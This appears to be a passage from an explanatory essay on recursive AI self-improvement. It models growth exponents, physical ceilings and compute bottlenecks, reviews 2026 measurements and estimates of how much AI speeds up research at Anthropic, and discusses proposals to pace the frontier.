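John Storrs Hall reaches a conclusion close to Hanson's by looking at the choices of a single AI. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), he estimates that 30,000 people were working on improving AI, so one more worker of human ability, even an AI working on itself, would hardly change the pace. He argues that the AI would do better to earn a salary as an accountant and buy new hardware and software every year. It might get better at designing chips, but so would Intel, so buying would remain the better deal.

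Hall then works out what he considers an upper limit. He assumes that all 30,000 researchers resign and spend their salaries on running AI replacements, that hardware gets cheaper at the usual rate, and that the software improves equally fast. The workforce would then grow about 3.3-fold a year, from the equivalent of 30,000 people to 5 billion in a decade.

The argument about trade works while the AI is a small part of the market and others will sell it what it needs, but not if its copies make up most of the field. The problem with Hall's upper limit is that it assumes hardware and software keep improving at the same percentage rate even after the workforce has grown more than 100,000-fold, which in effect sets p at 1. In Solomonoff's model the rate rises with the workforce, so growth passes any such limit. For Hall's figure to hold, ideas would have to become harder to find exactly as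 fast as the workforce grows, or the need for factories and experiments would have to limit the rate of improvement.

### Ceilings

Physics limits any such growth. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A human brain uses about 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at that minimum. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that the brain uses a million times the minimum energy for each operation. Its signals also travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that thinking a million times as fast as a person should be physically possible without exotic hardware, though this doesn't show that anyone could build such a machine.

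Suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting level. With c at 1 per year, a system with p = 0.5 would take 1,998 years to reach it. With p = 1 it would take about 14 years, and with p = 1.5 about 18 hours less than two years. The ceiling is the same in all three cases, so we can't work out from the ceiling alone how quickly a system will approach it.

A ceiling may also slow growth on the way up. A common model multiplies the growth rate by 1 − S/M, where M is the ceiling. If M is a million, a system that has improved a thousandfold grows only 0.1% more slowly than it would without a ceiling. If M is 2, growth is half as fast from the start and soon almost stops. The slowdown depends on how close the system is to the ceiling, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the limit of intelligence.

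Performance on some tasks has a hard limit. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi in the fewest possible moves cannot use fewer, and a proven lower bound limits how much faster matrix multiplication can get. Such a system can still get better at other things. But if its research depends on a step that is already as fast as it can be, that step takes up a growing share of the time as everything else speeds up, and p falls long before the system approaches the limits of physics.

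## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The exponent in the growth equation depends on how much a better system adds to research effort and on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Measurements of either were scarce until AI companies began reporting on their own research. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders still see only what the companies publish. The published figures also measure several different things.

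### Shares of the work

Anthropic estimated that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development (R&D) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the estimate in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised what Claude led.

Different curves through the same two points give different forecasts. If the February share was 1%, a straight line reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches about 92%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

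The same share of AI-led work can also correspond to different speedups. Suppose people at a laboratory lead 100 projects, then give an AI 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done. The AI now leads 26% of the projects, but the original 100 take as long as before. If the AI instead takes over 26 of the original 100 and finishes them instantly, people still have 74% of the work to do, so the laboratory finishes the 100 projects at most 1.35 times as fast. A reader commented on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that such shares are relatively useless because they ignore how AI changes what a company works on.

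The figures for code are larger. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But an earlier post on the Redwood Research blog had guessed that engineers might become less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. People also have to check the code, and The Decoder reports that this review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

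Choosing what to work on may matter more than writing the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The test measures research judgement more directly than a count of lines of code does, but humans were most likely to choose poorly at these difficult points, so the result may not hold for ordinary decisions.

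### From lines of code to research output

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what this implies for research output, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that the new code is as good as the old, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, research output is the square root of the product of code output and the output of all other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

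The answer could depend on how well code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. At σ = 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is high, they are nearly interchangeable.

When the amount of code written rises eightfold, σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work, has little effect on the estimated overall speedup. If code is a poor substitute, people write eight times as much only if coding has become far quicker, and they spend the time they save on other work. If it is a good substitute, they shift time into coding, so a smaller coding speedup explains the same increase. Kwa shows that these two effects almost cancel when the increase is near 7.4-fold.

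They don't cancel for the 45-fold increase in the October filing. The table applies Kwa's equations to both figures.

| σ | Coding speedup behind 8 times the code | Research output | Coding speedup behind 45 times the code | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.7 | 550 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 23 | 12.2 |

The larger figure is therefore less informative about research than the smaller one was, unless someone also measures how researchers now divide their time. The two figures also have different baselines and may count code differently, so we can't conclude from them that output rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

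Kwa's assumption about quality is the weakest. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, eight times as many lines is equivalent to only about 4.4 times as much code. With that adjustment, a version of the model that separates routine code from important code gives about twice the research output. Researchers may also write programs they barely need, or more code because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times, and notes that others at METR disagree.

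Surveys of researchers have their own problems. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a median fourfold increase in their output, but in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged a staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. A METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. These can differ widely. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes instead of days, but the speedup would overstate the value gained if the dashboard wasn't worth days of work.

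People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In its 2025 trial, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, and some of the developers had little practice with them, so the result is weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed now. METR has since been unable to run a controlled trial in the same way because developers don't want to work without AI.

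### Measuring the pace itself

METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR's team. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and AI use.

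The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

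The public also can't check the strongest evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of what its staff found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Some of the public evidence depends on models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could see one jump and no lasting change of pace.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but it matters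 because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR's baseline starts at about the same time, so the recent acceleration is in addition to the 2024 speedup. But the 2024 speedup shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace by itself.

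METR also tracks the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete reliably. The Next Web reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. Task length measures what a model can do alone, which may improve long before research speeds up. The measure is also becoming less useful, because longer tasks take longer to build and to time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

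### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and they think other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration, Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. AI mostly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Globaia quotes researchers who see "signs of life". Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

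Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, software must contribute three, so software research must go three times as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds of the total, software research must go 2.5 times as fast.

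The second step accounts for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speedup of labour must be the square of the speedup of software research. Given the uncertainty about the total and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that labour must have become about four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times by now, because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12 times.

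Kwa's July figure fits this picture less well. Under a similar rule, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 makes R&D only 1.77 times as fast. If software contributes half of all progress, capability then improves only about 1.4 times as fast. Either researchers sped up a great deal between spring and autumn, AI helped with much more than code, or something else contributed to the acceleration.

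Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that more computing power for experiments also contributed. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out, and a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong reason to buy more of it. Suppose software research goes 2.5 times as fast. With no extra computing power for experiments, labour must be 5.3 times as productive under the 0.55 rule. With 2.5 times as much, labour needs to be only 2.5 times as productive, since 2.5^0.55 × 2.5^0.45 = 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, labour then explains 55% of the speedup. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

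If the company bought the extra computers because AI had made them more useful, AI deserves some of the credit for the past year's progress. But including that credit in a forecast would overstate what a self-improving system could do with a fixed stock of computers, because better software alone doesn't supply more chips.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

How far such a system could go depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power for experiments. The next table assumes that the two start out equally important and that only labour increases.

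| σ | Research output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling however many researchers the system can run. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is twice the starting output. When σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, because choosing experiments well, or reasoning that makes them unnecessary, can replace computing power without limit.

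Economists can estimate σ from what firms buy. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of computing and firms then use 20% more computing power per researcher, σ is about 2. If the amount of computing power per researcher doesn't change, σ is 0. The method assumes that firms choose the cheapest combination of researchers and computing, and that nothing else changes their needs at the same time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied it to four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so self-improvement could accelerate without being limited by computing power. In their second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is about 0. Labour and computing power are then strong complements, so faster thinking alone achieves almost nothing.

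The same purchases can support both answers because the two models measure experiments differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a firm responds by using 300 times as much of it per researcher. This very strong response gives a σ of about 2.5. But suppose a useful experiment now also takes 300 times as much computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas on models near the size of the latest ones. Each researcher then runs as many experiments as before, even though each one costs 30 times as much relative to wages. The firm has not substituted labour for experiments, so σ is 0.

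So the disagreement is about whether experiments on small models reveal what will work on large ones. A record of purchases can't show whether they do, and four firms over eleven years provide few observations. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data on wages and research computing are limited, and plan randomised trials. A trial could give some researchers more computing power and others more AI help, then compare their progress.

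Human labour can become a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, some of which only people can do. A technical advance may make AI cheaper to run, or it may reduce the number of tasks that need people. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of another, is 0.5. Suppose also that only people can do a fifth of the tasks, and AI does the rest in unlimited quantity. If people concentrate on their fifth, research output can rise at most 25-fold, however cheap AI becomes. If AI learns to do half of those remaining tasks, the ceiling rises to 100-fold. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of it would stop the growth first.

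### Estimates of the growth exponent

The other part of the exponent is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists often summarise this with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the growth equation, r is a/b, where a is the exponent for research effort and b is the exponent for difficulty. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

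Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that r is about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, just under the threshold of 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that r for AI software is more likely than not above 1. A later Forethought model by Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

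To turn r into the growth exponent p, we also need the value of a. The table uses p = 1 + a − b. The middle column assumes research effort grows in proportion to the system's level, so a = 1. The last column uses the same difficulty but holds computing power for experiments fixed and applies the 0.55 rule, so a = 0.55.

| Returns r | p if experiments keep pace | p with a fixed stock of computers |
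|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.95 |
| 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 1.27 |

Forethought's range therefore runs from growth that slows rapidly to growth that would become infinite in a finite time. Its central value leads to an explosion only if experiments keep pace. If the supply of computers is fixed and the 0.55 rule holds, r would have to exceed about 1.8 for an explosion.

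This is also the main objection to the estimates. The researchers in the historical data had more and more computing power, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to their effort may have come from the added computing power. Davidson and Eth reply that AI researchers could get more out of the same computers by running smaller experiments and choosing them better. That reply holds only if small experiments are informative enough, and Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on whether they are.

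*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two feedback loops that a single exponent combines. Better algorithms directly affect how hard the next ones are to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research. The second loop can weaken when people, compute for experiments, or compute for running AI become scarce. A shortage of data or training compute can also hold back AI capability. An exponent estimated from a period when none of these was scarce may be too high once one of them is.

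METR's result offers some evidence about p because it concerns AI research itself. If the capability index rises by about the same number of points with every doubling of capability, exponential growth (p = 1) appears as a straight line. A line that gets steeper, as Anthropic's did, suggests that p is above 1 or that an additional input is coming from outside the loop, such as computing power for experiments. One year of data is too little to distinguish these explanations. METR's staff found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement.

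Forecasters had expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had written that he would expect powerful AI much sooner if the productivity gain proved far higher than he thought. He called the question unusually easy to settle with data that companies could collect.

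### Proposals to slow the loop

These measurements have begun to affect policy. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already met both conditions, while Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Applying this kind of rule requires an agreed baseline and an agreed way to separate AI's contribution from that of extra computers, and neither exists yet.

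In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

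A wait before using each new model lengthens the cycle without changing how much each model adds. If a new model normally takes four months to help produce the next, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to about seven months, and the number of generations in two years falls from six to between three and four. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Tadepalli's analysis supports limiting computing power for R&D instead. Such limits would slow research most if experiments and labour are complements, and least if AI can find ways to do without the experiments.
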